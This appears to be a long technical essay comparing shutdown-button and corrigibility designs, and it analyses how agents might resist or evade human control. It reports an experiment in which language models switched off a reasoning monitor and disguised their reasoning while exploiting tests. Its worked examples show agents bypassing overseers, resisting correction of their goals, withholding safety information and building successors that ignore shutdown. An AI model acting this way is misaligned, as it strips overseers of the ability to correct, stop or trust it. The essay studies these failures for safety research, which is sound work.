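The system could also have an incentive to make false predictions. This can happen if a separate part of it, the predictor, is rewarded for accuracy, because only the prediction for the chosen action can be checked against the outcome. Suppose one action yields 50 points on average but its results vary widely, while another reliably yields 30. If the predictor gives the first action a value of 20, the agent chooses the second, the predictor is rewarded for an exactly correct prediction, and the false one is never tested. Hudson proposes a zero-sum competition between two predictors,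 which keeps the incentive for accuracy but removes the incentive to influence the agent's choice.

### What Holtman's term needs instead

Holtman's correction term and Hudson's transformation lead to much the same behaviour, but Holtman's agent has to calculate what it could achieve under both the old goal and the new one. Hudson's agent needs only the value under the old goal, so it doesn't have to predict how well it would do under a goal that people may not have written yet. Hudson's design also has no subtracted amount that the agent could lower by sabotaging itself.

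Holtman's agent also needs an input terminal that reliably records the current and previous reward functions, so that it can detect a change and compensate by the right amount. His basic model assumes that the probability of each action's results is known, while the later learning agent estimates these probabilities and then plans with them. Hudson's agent needs a refusal option that works and has to stay short-sighted.

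Hudson claims that his method also works for "model-free" agents, which learn the value of actions directly from experience, without an explicit model that predicts the world's next state. This follows from the formula, since many such agents already estimate Q_G. He also lets the agent know that it exists and that its goal can change, whereas earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on safely interruptible agents left the agent and the shutdown signals out of the agent's description of the world.

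However, self-knowledge doesn't distinguish Hudson's agent from Holtman's. Holtman's agent has a fixed outer reward function and an inner one that people can replace. Holtman reports that designers can build a self-aware agent that protects the outer function and leaves the inner one open to change.

The larger difference is how the agent acquires the safety property. Holtman's agent calculates its correction term whenever it plans, so its indifference comes from its program. A model-free network receives R_C only as a training signal, so Hudson's theorem applies only if the network has learned to maximise R_C. Hudson's method can be used on systems where Holtman's is hard to apply, but it gives less assurance that the trained system has the property.

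### From gridworlds to language models

This difference matters for language models, because developers train them and can't simply rewrite their objectives. Hudson would give the model a second output that predicts Q_G. Both outputs draw on the same information inside the network, so he regards the predictions as the agent's own beliefs. During training, the system samples several actions and reinforces those whose R_C is above the average.

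Garriga-Alonso thought this would be difficult for models that choose among a huge number of actions. Hudson replied that a language model, whose actions are stretches of text, could estimate the value of its situation before and after each action without estimating a value for every alternative. Garriga-Alonso also pointed out that learning these values takes many steps in a setting where the agent isn't yet corrigible, which seems feasible only in simulation. Hudson agreed that training outside a simulation is difficult, but said this was true of any advanced AI. He would start with a pretrained model that already understands the world, which should shorten the process.

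For the revised paper, Hudson tested three language models on 64 coding problems each. A fourth model monitored their reasoning, but they could switch it off. With an ordinary goal, Kimi-K2.5 switched it off on 87.5% of problems, GLM-5-Turbo on all of them and GPT-OSS-120B on 32.8%. When given a description of the transformed goal instead, Kimi-K2.5 switched it off on 3.1% and the other two never did. With the ordinary goal, Kimi-K2.5 also tried to disguise its reasoning in almost half of the cases in which it exploited the tests, and this fell to 0.2% with the transformed goal. All three models passed the tests at least as often as with the ordinary goal.

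Hudson gave the models the transformed goal as a written instruction rather than training them on R_C. Since the instruction included leaving the monitor on, the first result shows mainly that the models obeyed it. The drop in disguised reasoning is closer to what the theory predicts, because a model that acts as if the monitor were off has no reason to disguise its reasoning. But the two instructions also differed in other ways, so the transformation may not account for the whole drop. To test the method itself, researchers would have to train a language model on R_C and then give it a chance to block an update that was not mentioned in any instruction.

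## What accepting a stop leaves unprotected

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets three conditions for keeping an agent under human control. Hudson claims to meet only the first, obedience. An agent that obeys a shutdown order can still keep people from learning that they should give one, or harm them by stopping.

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep a user talking as long as possible, whether or not she values the conversation. It can steer the conversation so that she never tells it to stop, or it can ignore her when she does and open a new chat window.

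### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Write U for the value of the outcome to the human and U_stop for what that value would be if the agent shut down, with 0 as a neutral outcome. The conditions are:

- Obedience: Pr(shutdown | do(press)) = 1. If someone presses the button, the agent and all its sub-agents shut down.
- Vigilance: if E[U | x] < E[U_stop | x], the human presses the button. Here x is what she can observe. She may also press when she doesn't need to.
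- Caution: E[U_stop] ≥ 0. On average, a shutdown leaves the human no worse off than neutral.

If an agent obeys, is cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant, then E[U] ≥ 0, so on average the human doesn't lose by having it. The proof covers each observation she might make. If she then presses the button, the agent shuts down and she gets U_stop. If she doesn't, vigilance means that she expects at least as much from letting the agent continue as from shutting it down. Either way she expects at least U_stop, and caution means that the average of U_stop is at least 0.

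Carey and Everitt also proved that if the agent is obedient and the human is vigilant, she does at least as well as she would with a shutdown even if she changes her mind, provided the change doesn't make her less vigilant. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent that works out for itself when she would want a shutdown. For example, a chatbot might manipulate the user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then do the opposite of what she asks. This serves her present preferences, but if she came to care only about being obeyed, the result would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 for a shutdown.

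The guarantee covers only the average outcome, so some manipulation is still possible. In one of the paper's examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human may still prefer to let it run.

### What each kind of indifference secures

Carey and Everitt compare the compensating term, which they call utility indifference, with causal indifference, an idea that they trace to Jessica Taylor. A causally indifferent agent chooses the plan with the highest

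E[N | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)].

Causal indifference adds these two scores together, so the agent prepares for a button press but gains nothing by causing or preventing one. In Carey and Everitt's version, the shutdown objective S subtracts a large penalty k if the agent fails to shut down. Wentworth and Lorell later gave the two scores to separate sub-agents, each with a veto.

In the example of the two machines, a compensated agent built the unstoppable one, worth 10 under N, instead of the obedient one, worth 9. A causally indifferent agent compares 10 − k with 9, so it builds the obedient machine whenever k is more than 1. Carey and Everitt proved that causal indifference ensures obedience as long as some obedient plan exists. Utility indifference ensures it only if the agent's earlier actions happen to leave shutdown possible, and only for presses that actually occur.

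Neither method secures vigilance or caution, and the proofs that these agents benefit people must assume both. In a counterexample where vigilance fails, a user wants a shutdown half the time. If the agent leaves her alone, she asks for one exactly when she wants it, but if it manipulates her, she may fail to ask. The agent's normal objective slightly favours manipulation, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her and then obey whatever she says. When she wants a shutdown but doesn't ask, the outcome is worth −4 to her, which lowers her average to −0.25.

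Causal indifference also gives the agent strange expectations about people. It plans as if the button's state didn't depend on people's intentions, so it plans for cases where people try to shut it down but the button stays up. Taylor's 2016 post *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* considers telling people not to use bombs when the button fails to go down, but rejects this as brittle and unrealistic. Holtman's counterfactual planner has a similar problem because the people in its planning world attack the factory when its terminal seems broken.

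### The farmer who isn't told

Suppose an agent mixes animal feed, and one batch in ten contains a toxin. A good batch is worth 10 to the farmer and a contaminated one is worth −200. The agent's normal objective gives it 10 points for any finished batch. It has the test results, but sending them to the farmer would delay the work and lose the agent 1 point.

A compensated agent compares 10 with 9 and sends nothing. A causally indifferent agent also sends nothing, because it can shut down equally well whether or not the farmer has the results. Both would stop the mixer at once if she pressed the button. But if she has never heard of the toxin, she lets every batch through, for an average value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. With the results, she would stop the contaminated batches, and the average would be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

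A farmer who knows that one batch in ten is contaminated, but not which, can be vigilant by stopping them all, which avoids the harm but leaves her without feed. If a contaminated batch were worth only −50, letting every batch through would be worth 4 per batch on average, so she could be vigilant without ever pressing the button. The agent would then meet all three conditions while telling her nothing about the toxin, provided that stopping the mixer is harmless. Vigilance requires her to act well on the information she has, which may be much less than the agent could give her.

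### The job that can't stop halfway

Shutting down an agent can do harm if the agent has planned as if nobody would stop it. Suppose an agent is replacing a hospital's power supply. It can switch off the old supply and install the new one in a single operation, which is worth 10 if finished but −100 if a shutdown halfway through leaves the hospital without power. Or it can replace the supply ward by ward, which is worth 8 if finished, because it takes longer, and 0 if a shutdown interrupts it halfway.

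With a 20% chance of a shutdown halfway through, the single operation is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 and the slower job is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Holtman's and Hudson's agents still choose the single operation, because they leave the shutdown out of the calculation and compare 10 with 8.

The choice also makes the button less useful. If someone discovers, after the old supply is off, that the new one is faulty and that carrying on is worth −50, a vigilant human still won't press it, because stopping is worth −100. Carey and Everitt included caution to rule out this kind of agent, which avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

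Adding the blackout to the shutdown objective doesn't change a compensated agent's choice, just as penalising runaway machinery didn't. With the blackout added, a causally indifferent agent would compare 10 − 100 with 8 + 0 and work ward by ward. Thornley's agent would also work ward by ward if its objective counted blackouts in short runs. But the designer has to foresee the blackout. Holtman's penalty for neglected shutdown equipment also protects only what the shutdown objective counts.

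Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It works whenever some plan meets all three conditions, but vigilance and caution are defined in terms of U, the human's true utility. A designer who could write down U could have the agent maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training an agent to describe the consequences of its plans, having AI advisers debate them, and penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. Even obedience needs a definition of shutdown, since cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity grid may be dangerous, and an agent may have handed its work to others.

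### Ranking honesty above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to secure good behaviour without giving the agent the human's true utility. The agent plays a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which it can also send messages. It can act at once, wait for approval or switch itself off, and it receives five separate scores:

1. Deference, U₁: +1 if it waits for approval, −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
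2. Switch access, U₂: minus the size of any change it makes to the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. Truthfulness, U₃: +1 if everything it says is true, −1 if anything is false.
4. Low impact, U₄: from 0 down to −1, depending on how much it changes the prospects of a list of other goals, compared with doing nothing.
5. Task reward, U₅: between −B and B.

The agent maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and must satisfy

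α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c|,

where c is the impact penalty closest to zero that the agent can incur. These gaps make the sum behave like a strict ranking. If B is 10 and c is −0.5, for example, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 are enough. Waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 73 = 146 points, while the most the agent could lose by it on truthfulness, impact and the task is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145. Telling the truth instead of lying gains 84 points and loses at most 61. Avoiding even the smallest impact gains 20.5 points, while the whole task can't make a difference of more than 20.

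Nayebi proved that in a single round the best policy always waits, leaves the switch as it was, never lies and incurs no impact penalty, and that it pursues the task only within those limits. The result doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty or on the human's rationality. An agent that has learned everything about its overseer still waits for her approval, even if she often makes mistakes, so ranking these requirements above the task avoids the problem of fully updated deference.

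The ranking also gives the agent a reason to be honest, which indifference doesn't. Indifference removes the motive to deceive people about the button, but any small gain from deception can then decide the matter, as the missing test results did. With the ranking, the agent would lose 84 points by telling the farmer that a contaminated batch is clean, more than it could gain from everything ranked lower.

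The agent can still say nothing, because an empty message counts as true. Nayebi notes that a truthful message may omit crucial facts, and that the agent chooses, from the truthful messages with the least impact, the one that best serves its task. If the task reward is the farmer's own utility, the agent sends her the test results. If the reward is the number of finished batches, the agent asks for approval and leaves out the toxin. Nayebi relies on the low-impact score to block true but misleading messages that lead to irreversible outcomes, which works here only if contaminated feed would damage one of the listed goals. The ranking therefore makes honesty an aim in itself, but the agent keeps people informed only as far as the other scores require.

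A designer could instead reward the agent for what the farmer knows, but would have to specify which facts matter to her. The blog post *The limits of corrigibility* argues that strong corrigibility requires, in all but a few simple cases, working out human values, and that this matters more as an agent's decisions become more powerful and long-term.

### The costs of a strict ranking

An agent that always waits for its overseer will wait during a fire if the overseer is asleep. The ranking is designed so that no task reward can outweigh a loss on deference, and this is also its most obvious drawback.

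Deferring to people doesn't ensure that they benefit, either. In one of Nayebi's examples, the agent's plan is worth −2, a shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The agent behaves perfectly, and the human gets −2. Nayebi can prove that the human benefits only by assuming Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution, which the results for indifferent agents also required. The low-impact score does make caution more likely. For example, it would penalise cutting off the hospital's power if the list of goals included keeping the wards supplied.

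The switch-access score penalises changes in either direction. Nayebi chose this so that the agent wouldn't keep accumulating ways to be shut down. But the score penalises an agent as much for repairing a switch that is about to fail as for breaking a working one. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them.

The low-impact score can also discourage useful tasks. Nayebi's proof assumes that the agent can always send a truthful message that leads to no impact penalty. If a task would unavoidably affect one of the listed goals, the agent seems to have a reason to talk the overseer out of approving it, because avoiding the impact ranks above doing the task.

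If the agent has to learn its scores, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has a penalised impact in a single round is at most

(ε_plan + 4ε_model) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Here ε_plan is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, ε_model is the largest error in its learned total score, and each Δ is the margin by which the weights satisfy one of the three inequalities. In the example, the margins are 1, 23 and 0.5, so an error of 0.01 in the total score allows a failure rate of about 12%. Wider gaps between the weights would lower that rate. The theorem limits the largest error in any situation, although the paper's abstract uses mean-squared error. A learned score that is accurate on average but badly wrong in a rare case therefore doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

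The results are much weaker for agents that plan ahead, because later rewards can outweigh the margins. Each margin has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅, and γ is how much a reward one step ahead counts compared with one now. Nayebi's limits require γ to be below one third, but the order of the weights seems to require it to be below one tenth, because M is more than 4.5α₄ and the margin for the low-impact score is less than α₄. In Holtman's car factory, γ was 0.9. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards for agents with a higher γ.

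Heavy discounting also weakens the limit on failures, because the formula divides by γ again for each further step. Even with γ at one tenth, ten steps multiply the permitted failure rate by more than a billion, so the theorem is useful only if the errors are almost zero. The multi-step guarantee of benefit is narrower still. It requires the worst safe step to be worth at least B, the most that any step can be worth, and then allows no error at all.

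Nayebi's agents pass on their values because the model defines creating a successor as copying all five scores into it. If an attacker alters a copy, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi first described the framework as "implementable", but in the version published in 2026 Nayebi describes it as a guide to what designers should estimate, not a ready-made solution for current language models.

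## What happens when the objective under the button is itself learned

Nayebi's agent waits for approval because its designer ranks waiting above everything else. Holtman and Hudson instead add a layer that makes an agent accept shutdown under almost any normal objective, so a designer can use a value learner as that objective. This would avoid a weakness that Hudson sees in the off-switch game, whose result requires an agent that already tries to serve a human's utility function. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will do this.

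The simplest learned objective scores a plan a by its average value over the goals that the agent still thinks possible:

N(a) = Σ_θ P(θ | o) · U_θ(a).

Here θ ranges over the possible goals, o is the evidence so far, and U_θ(a) is the value of plan a if θ is what people want. Milli and colleagues proved that the optimal robot in their repeated game chooses this way. The worked examples below are original analysis that combines published parts with invented numbers.

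### Accepting a stop without being in doubt

Suppose a bold plan is worth 10 if the agent has read people's wishes correctly and −50 if it hasn't. An overseer sees the plan before it can do any damage. She stops every wrong plan and, by mistake, 2% of the right ones.

At 99.9% confidence, bypassing her is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 50 = 9.94. Leaving her able to press the button is worth 0.999 × 0.98 × 10 ≈ 9.79. A plain learner, with no layer, therefore bypasses her, as it does at any confidence above about 99.6%. It will even give up some points to do so. If the bypass loses 0.1 points, the two agents score their options as follows.

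| | Leave the button open | Bypass the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 9.79 | 9.84 |
| Learner with a button layer | 9.94 | 9.84 |

The layered agent plans as if nobody could stop it, so taking the bypass loses it only 0.1 points. As in Holtman's car factory, the agent might take the bypass if it lost nothing by doing so.

If the overseer presses the button, the plain learner's confidence falls only to about 95%. It expects 7.1 points from carrying on and none from stopping, so it carries on if it can. The layered agent stops, because its confidence doesn't affect what it does after a press.

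*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* concludes that AI systems must represent uncertainty to defer to humans. *The Oversight Game* likewise describes uncertainty as a condition for permitting intervention in the off-switch game. This is true of an agent that defers because it expects to learn something. An agent can accept shutdown without expecting to learn anything, but it still needs uncertainty to have a reason to ask.

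If the agent really is right 99.9% of the time, accepting every press loses people about 0.15 points per plan because the overseer sometimes makes mistakes. But if an agent that reports 99.9% confidence is right only 99% of the time, bypassing the overseer is worth 9.4 points per plan and leaving the button open is worth 9.7. With these numbers, people are better off with the layer if the agent misreads them more than about once in 250 plans.

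### The price of leaving the overseer out

The layer also affects which plans the agent chooses. Suppose the agent is 90% confident in its reading, the overseer never errs, and a cautious plan is worth 5 whichever reading is right. The bold plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the overseer present, because she stops the agent in the bad cases and they score 0. An agent that plans as if she were absent also subtracts an expected loss of 5 for those cases, so it values the bold plan at 9 − 5 = 4. It therefore chooses the cautious plan, and people get 5 points instead of 9 on average.

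This happens whenever the agent's confidence is between 50% and about 92%. Below that range the cautious plan is better, and above it the bold plan looks better even without an overseer. The loss is largest near the top of the range, at just over 4 points.

Planning as if nobody will press the button usually makes an agent reckless, as with the hospital's power supply, but here it makes the agent too timid, because the agent doesn't count on a safeguard that would have worked. The compensating term that Soares and colleagues analysed makes the agent too bold instead. With that term, the agent values the bold plan at 10 whatever its confidence, just as it overvalued waiting in the off-switch example. At 40% confidence, it would choose the bold plan over the cautious one, although the bold plan is worth only 4.

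A designer could put the overseer, with her power to stop the agent, back into the planning world. The agent would then value the bold plan correctly, but it would again have a stake in whether she presses the button. If its confidence were above 99.6%, it would bypass an overseer who sometimes errs.

### The press as a message

The designer can instead remove the button's effect from the planning world but keep the information that a press carries. In Holtman's stop-button design, people in the planning world can still press the button, but pressing it doesn't stop the agent. If the normal objective makes the agent a value learner that plans to learn, the agent can treat such a press as evidence of what people want.

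*The Veto Variable* (2026) analyses human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but excludes agents that learn their objective. Its argument covers agents that treat their goal as settled and human intervention as outside interference with no corrective value. For a value learner, a button press has corrective value, so the agent may want to cause one.

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely. The bold plan for A is worth 10 under A and −50 under B, and the bold plan for B is worth −50 under A and 10 under B. A cautious plan is worth 6 under both, and asking people which goal is right subtracts 1 point. A perfect overseer presses the button as soon as the agent starts the wrong bold plan, before the plan does any harm.

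In the planning world, the agent can start the plan for A and learn from the shutdown button whether she wants A or B. If she doesn't press it, the agent finishes the plan and gets 10 points. If she does, it switches to the plan for B and also gets 10. Asking first would get it only 9, so it starts the plan for A without asking. In reality, a press shuts the agent down, and she presses half the time, so starting the plan for A is worth only 5 points on average.

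Holtman's compensating term doesn't prevent this. After a press, it brings the agent's total up to what the agent would have earned from that point under the normal objective, which for this learner is the 10 points it expects from switching plans. The term removes the difference between the normal and the shutdown objective but leaves in place any motive that comes from the normal objective itself.

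Such a motive can also lead the agent to prevent a press. Suppose the agent's learning rule will settle on an easy goal, worth 10 points, if nobody presses the button, and on a hard goal, worth 1 point, if someone does. The agent scores the outcome by whichever goal the rule settles on. If the chance of a press is 50%, the agent expects 5.5 points and would give up as many as 4.5 to make sure that nobody presses. The compensating term restores only what the normal objective would earn after the press, which is 1 point.

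Armstrong's compensatory reward for every change of goal would add the missing 9 points here, but it would remove the agent's reason to ask questions. Uninfluenceable learning would keep that reason and remove the incentive to prevent the button press, but the agent would still have an incentive to provoke presses for information.

A value learner may also assign negative value to the press itself. Holtman mentions, as a trivial example of an indirect incentive, a reward function that explicitly rewards the agent for preventing button presses. Nobody would write such a function on purpose, but an agent could learn a similar one. People are often upset when they press an emergency button, and a learner that attributes their distress to the press instead of the emergency may subtract 3 points for every press. It will then give up almost 3 points to prevent a press that would otherwise be certain.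 The compensating term preserves this penalty because the penalty is part of the normal objective.

One remedy is for the agent to plan as if presses carried no information and learn from them only after people restart it. It then has no reason to provoke a press as an experiment. But one press may not be enough to change its choice of plan. The learner that was 99.9% confident is still about 95% confident when it restarts. It values the bold plan at 7.1 without an overseer and again chooses it over the cautious plan. After a second press, if the overseer's errors are independent, its confidence falls to about 29% and it gives up the bold plan. The layer ensures that the agent stops both times, so people can press twice.

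### When the agent has learned the wrong way to stop

A designer might want the agent to learn the shutdown objective too, since a safe shutdown is hard to define. The layer offers much less protection in that case, because after a press the agent pursues the shutdown objective it has, and pressing the button again changes nothing.

The problem of deference can then return after people press the button. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that people want it to halt at once or to make its machinery safe first. Each action is worth 10 if it is the one they want and 0 otherwise, so each is worth 5 on average. If the agent expects a value of 9 from staying on to study the operators until it knows which they want, it stays on.

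An agent that is confident in the wrong reading of the shutdown objective is worse than an uncertain one. Suppose it has seen that operators were satisfied after many shutdowns, and has concluded that shutdowns are meant to satisfy them. After a press, it might falsely tell them that the problem is solved. Its behaviour before the press wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the compensating term balances the scores whatever the shutdown objective contains.

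The agent may even protect a mistaken shutdown objective from correction. Suppose the objective awards 20 points for satisfying the operators and 2 for halting, and someone wants to replace it with one that would make the agent halt. Holtman's first compensating term subtracts the 20 points that an agent with the old objective would earn after a press. An agent that halts earns only 2 points under the old objective, so the replacement would leave it 18 points worse off if the button is pressed. With a 50% chance of a press, the agent will give up as much as 9 points to prevent the correction.

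It is safer to specify the shutdown behavior by hand than to have the agent learn it. Holtman's stop-button agent does nothing after the button is pressed, and his terminal can have an emergency button that sends a reward function people prepared earlier, so neither design requires the agent to learn what stopping means. A fixed shutdown routine suits a paperclip factory better than a half-finished hospital power supply, so people may have to prepare a different routine for each kind of job.

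### Is fading deference a defect?

The value of a layer that keeps a learner stoppable depends partly on an older dispute about whether a well-designed learner stops deferring only once it no longer needs correction. If it does, people may not think the layer is worth adding.

Yudkowsky considers this fading of deference a defect and argues that adjusting the agent's uncertainty can't remove it. Deferring to people benefits the agent only if their behaviour reflects the true goal, but then observing them will end the deference. If the designer makes people's behaviour uninformative, the agent has no reason to defer to them. It will average over any uncertainty it can't resolve and treat the average as a fixed goal. For instance, if it thinks people want either paperclips or staples, it can fill half the universe with each, which probably scores better on average than anything people would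 do.

He argues that the same problem recurs when the goal is learned, because an agent will also resist changes to its rule for learning the goal. An attempted shutdown won't make the agent distrust this rule, because once it has updated on evidence, it trusts the result.

In an exchange reported by Astral Codex Ten, Russell objected to Yudkowsky that the paperclip example presupposes an agent that gives zero probability to everything people really want. He argued that an agent that starts with a broad range of possible goals and still has something to learn will act cautiously and ask permission. Even if it excludes the true goal but includes one that is 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, however uncertain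 it still is. He thinks any learning rule people can state today would end up far from human values. According to the essay, the crux is whether the agent's model of what people want could end up wrong in a way that can't be corrected.

Ivan Vendrov thinks fully updated deference is a weak argument against relying on uncertainty. He considers an agent whose candidate goals include the true one. If the agent refuses to shut down, it does so because it expects to serve the true goal better by continuing, and people benefit from the refusal unless that belief is false. A programming error could cause a false belief, but errors threaten almost any design. Vendrov takes more seriously the possibility that training favours effective action over accurate judgement. He therefore thinks the problem reduces to a bad choice of candidate goals and the competitive disadvantage of keeping beliefs accurate,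 though he doesn't claim that uncertainty solves either.

In a comment on Vendrov's argument, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained that the problem still matters to many of his colleagues because they expect to get the candidate goals wrong and hope corrigibility will let them avoid solving value learning first. Fully updated deference means that uncertainty alone can't do this, because the designer still needs a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the end. Christiano added that there is more reason for optimism if that end is far away. He understood Russell to hope that cognitive science can keep improving value learning as AI advances.

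Milli and colleagues accept the fading as a gain for the human, but they still recommend erring on the side of obedience while the robot's model may be wrong. The robot can do this by adopting the goal that makes the orders it has received most likely. They proved that such a robot follows the human's first order if at least one robot that acts on an estimate of her goal would.

One participant in another online discussion thinks that a rational agent cannot defer permanently, because people could keep changing their minds and the agent could never conclude that they were confused. But he expects a good reasoner to suspect that it has overlooked a possibility when people object strongly enough. He suggests a threshold of about 30 bits of evidence, or odds of a billion to one. If an overseer presses the button by mistake 2% of the time, each independent press supplies between five and six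 bits, so five or six presses would be about enough. The agent would have to leave the button working that long, though, and then think of the possibility it had missed. Carey's faulty agent could never have thought of it, because every goal it considered had the same wrong sign.

Vendrov seems right that the fading is harmless if the candidates include the true goal and the agent judges its own confidence well. Nayebi's proof that an agent can benefit people without being responsive to their control is consistent with Vendrov's view. But those two conditions are hard to meet. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats it as unrealistic to describe human preferences by a single precise utility function. If that is correct, a learner that considers only such functions has already ruled out the true goal. The layer is a safeguard against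 this.

### Planning against one's own predictions

A layered agent may correctly predict that people will press its button and still plan as if the press will have no effect. Yudkowsky doubts that a highly capable agent would keep doing this. His objection concerns coherence, which roughly means that an agent's choices all serve one goal and rest on one set of beliefs.

In an online exchange with Holtman, he argued that indifference schemes tend to amount to strange beliefs with strange consequences. An agent that acts as if the button had zero probability of being pressed will tend to remove it from its own design as useless. An agent that acts as if the probability were fixed at 10% can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion. Because it still acts as if there were a 90% chance of no press, it then plans as if perpetual motion were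 probably possible.

Yudkowsky's deeper worry is that people have to train a system in a setting where it couldn't kill them if it tried, and then rely on it in one where it could. He compares the layer to training an AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. He suspects that if people then made the AI much more intelligent, it would start acting as if the answer were 4.

Holtman replied that his agent's planning world has to be wrong about only one thing, the missing stop mechanism. He also argued that coherence depends on the reward function by which one judges the agent. An agent that plans perfectly to make paperclips looks incoherent if one scores it by the number of staples. Holtman gives a reward function by which the stop-button agent is perfectly rational in the real world:

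R^π = 1 if the agent takes the action that its policy π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

This shows that the agent's behaviour involves no logical contradiction. But as Holtman acknowledges, the same construction makes any behaviour count as rational, even that of a machine that only waves its arm. It therefore can't show that an agent would remain stoppable once it can change itself.

The reply has a gap when the agent can modify itself. The agent in the planning world is mostly indifferent to the parts of its computer between the input and the output, because its planned actions don't depend on them. Suppose π tells the agent to remove one of those parts to make an extra paperclip, with ten steps left. If the agent does this, it earns 1 point under R^π now and none later, because the broken computer no longer carries out π. If it refuses, it loses 1 point now and can earn 9 later. A true maximiser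 of R^π would refuse, but Holtman's agent removes the part. R^π therefore describes the agent correctly only if the agent's actions can't damage its computer. Holtman stated a similar assumption explicitly in an earlier proof, as constraint C1.

The agent also has no direct reason to correct its planning world, where nothing stops it. But a reader in the same discussion expected that a generally capable agent would eventually examine itself and either remove the stop mechanism or build a copy with accurate beliefs. Holtman accepts that a second learning system could teach an agent about its own computer, but none of his agents uses such a system to plan, which he sees as the designer's choice.

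That choice is available when people build the planner by hand. Yudkowsky's comparison applies better to a system whose planning comes entirely from training, where no fixed framework keeps the mistaken belief in place. *The Veto Variable* describes a more hopeful possibility, which it attributes to Christiano. Training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown might make corrigibility a stable attractor, a state the system tends to return to after small disturbances. The system would then have learned to prefer staying correctable, and this wouldn't require a false model.

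Building a successor is a harder test for Holtman's agent, because the planning world can describe other machines accurately. Suppose the agent has ten steps left and can spend the first one building a successor that makes 20 paperclips in each later step. People will press the button after the fourth step. A successor that obeys the button will make 60 paperclips and one that ignores it will make 180, so the agent builds the one that ignores it. Holtman concedes that a successor is unlikely to contain the original agent's safety mechanisms, because including them wouldn't be the best way to maximise reward in the planning world.

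When the objective is learned, the successor may also lose the ability to learn. If the agent scores the whole future by its current average over goals, it has reason to give the successor that average as a permanent goal. An uninfluenceable learner would pass on its learning process, because better information about the goal would help the successor choose better actions. That learner would still have no reason to include the button. All of this can happen even if the agent never notices the error in its own planning world.

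Holtman's limit on the agent's power gives some protection, because it measures the combined power of the agent and its successors. If the agent expects that total to exceed the threshold, the limit stops it before it finishes building its first successor. If the total passes the threshold only once the successor is running, the limit stops the original agent, but the successor keeps running.
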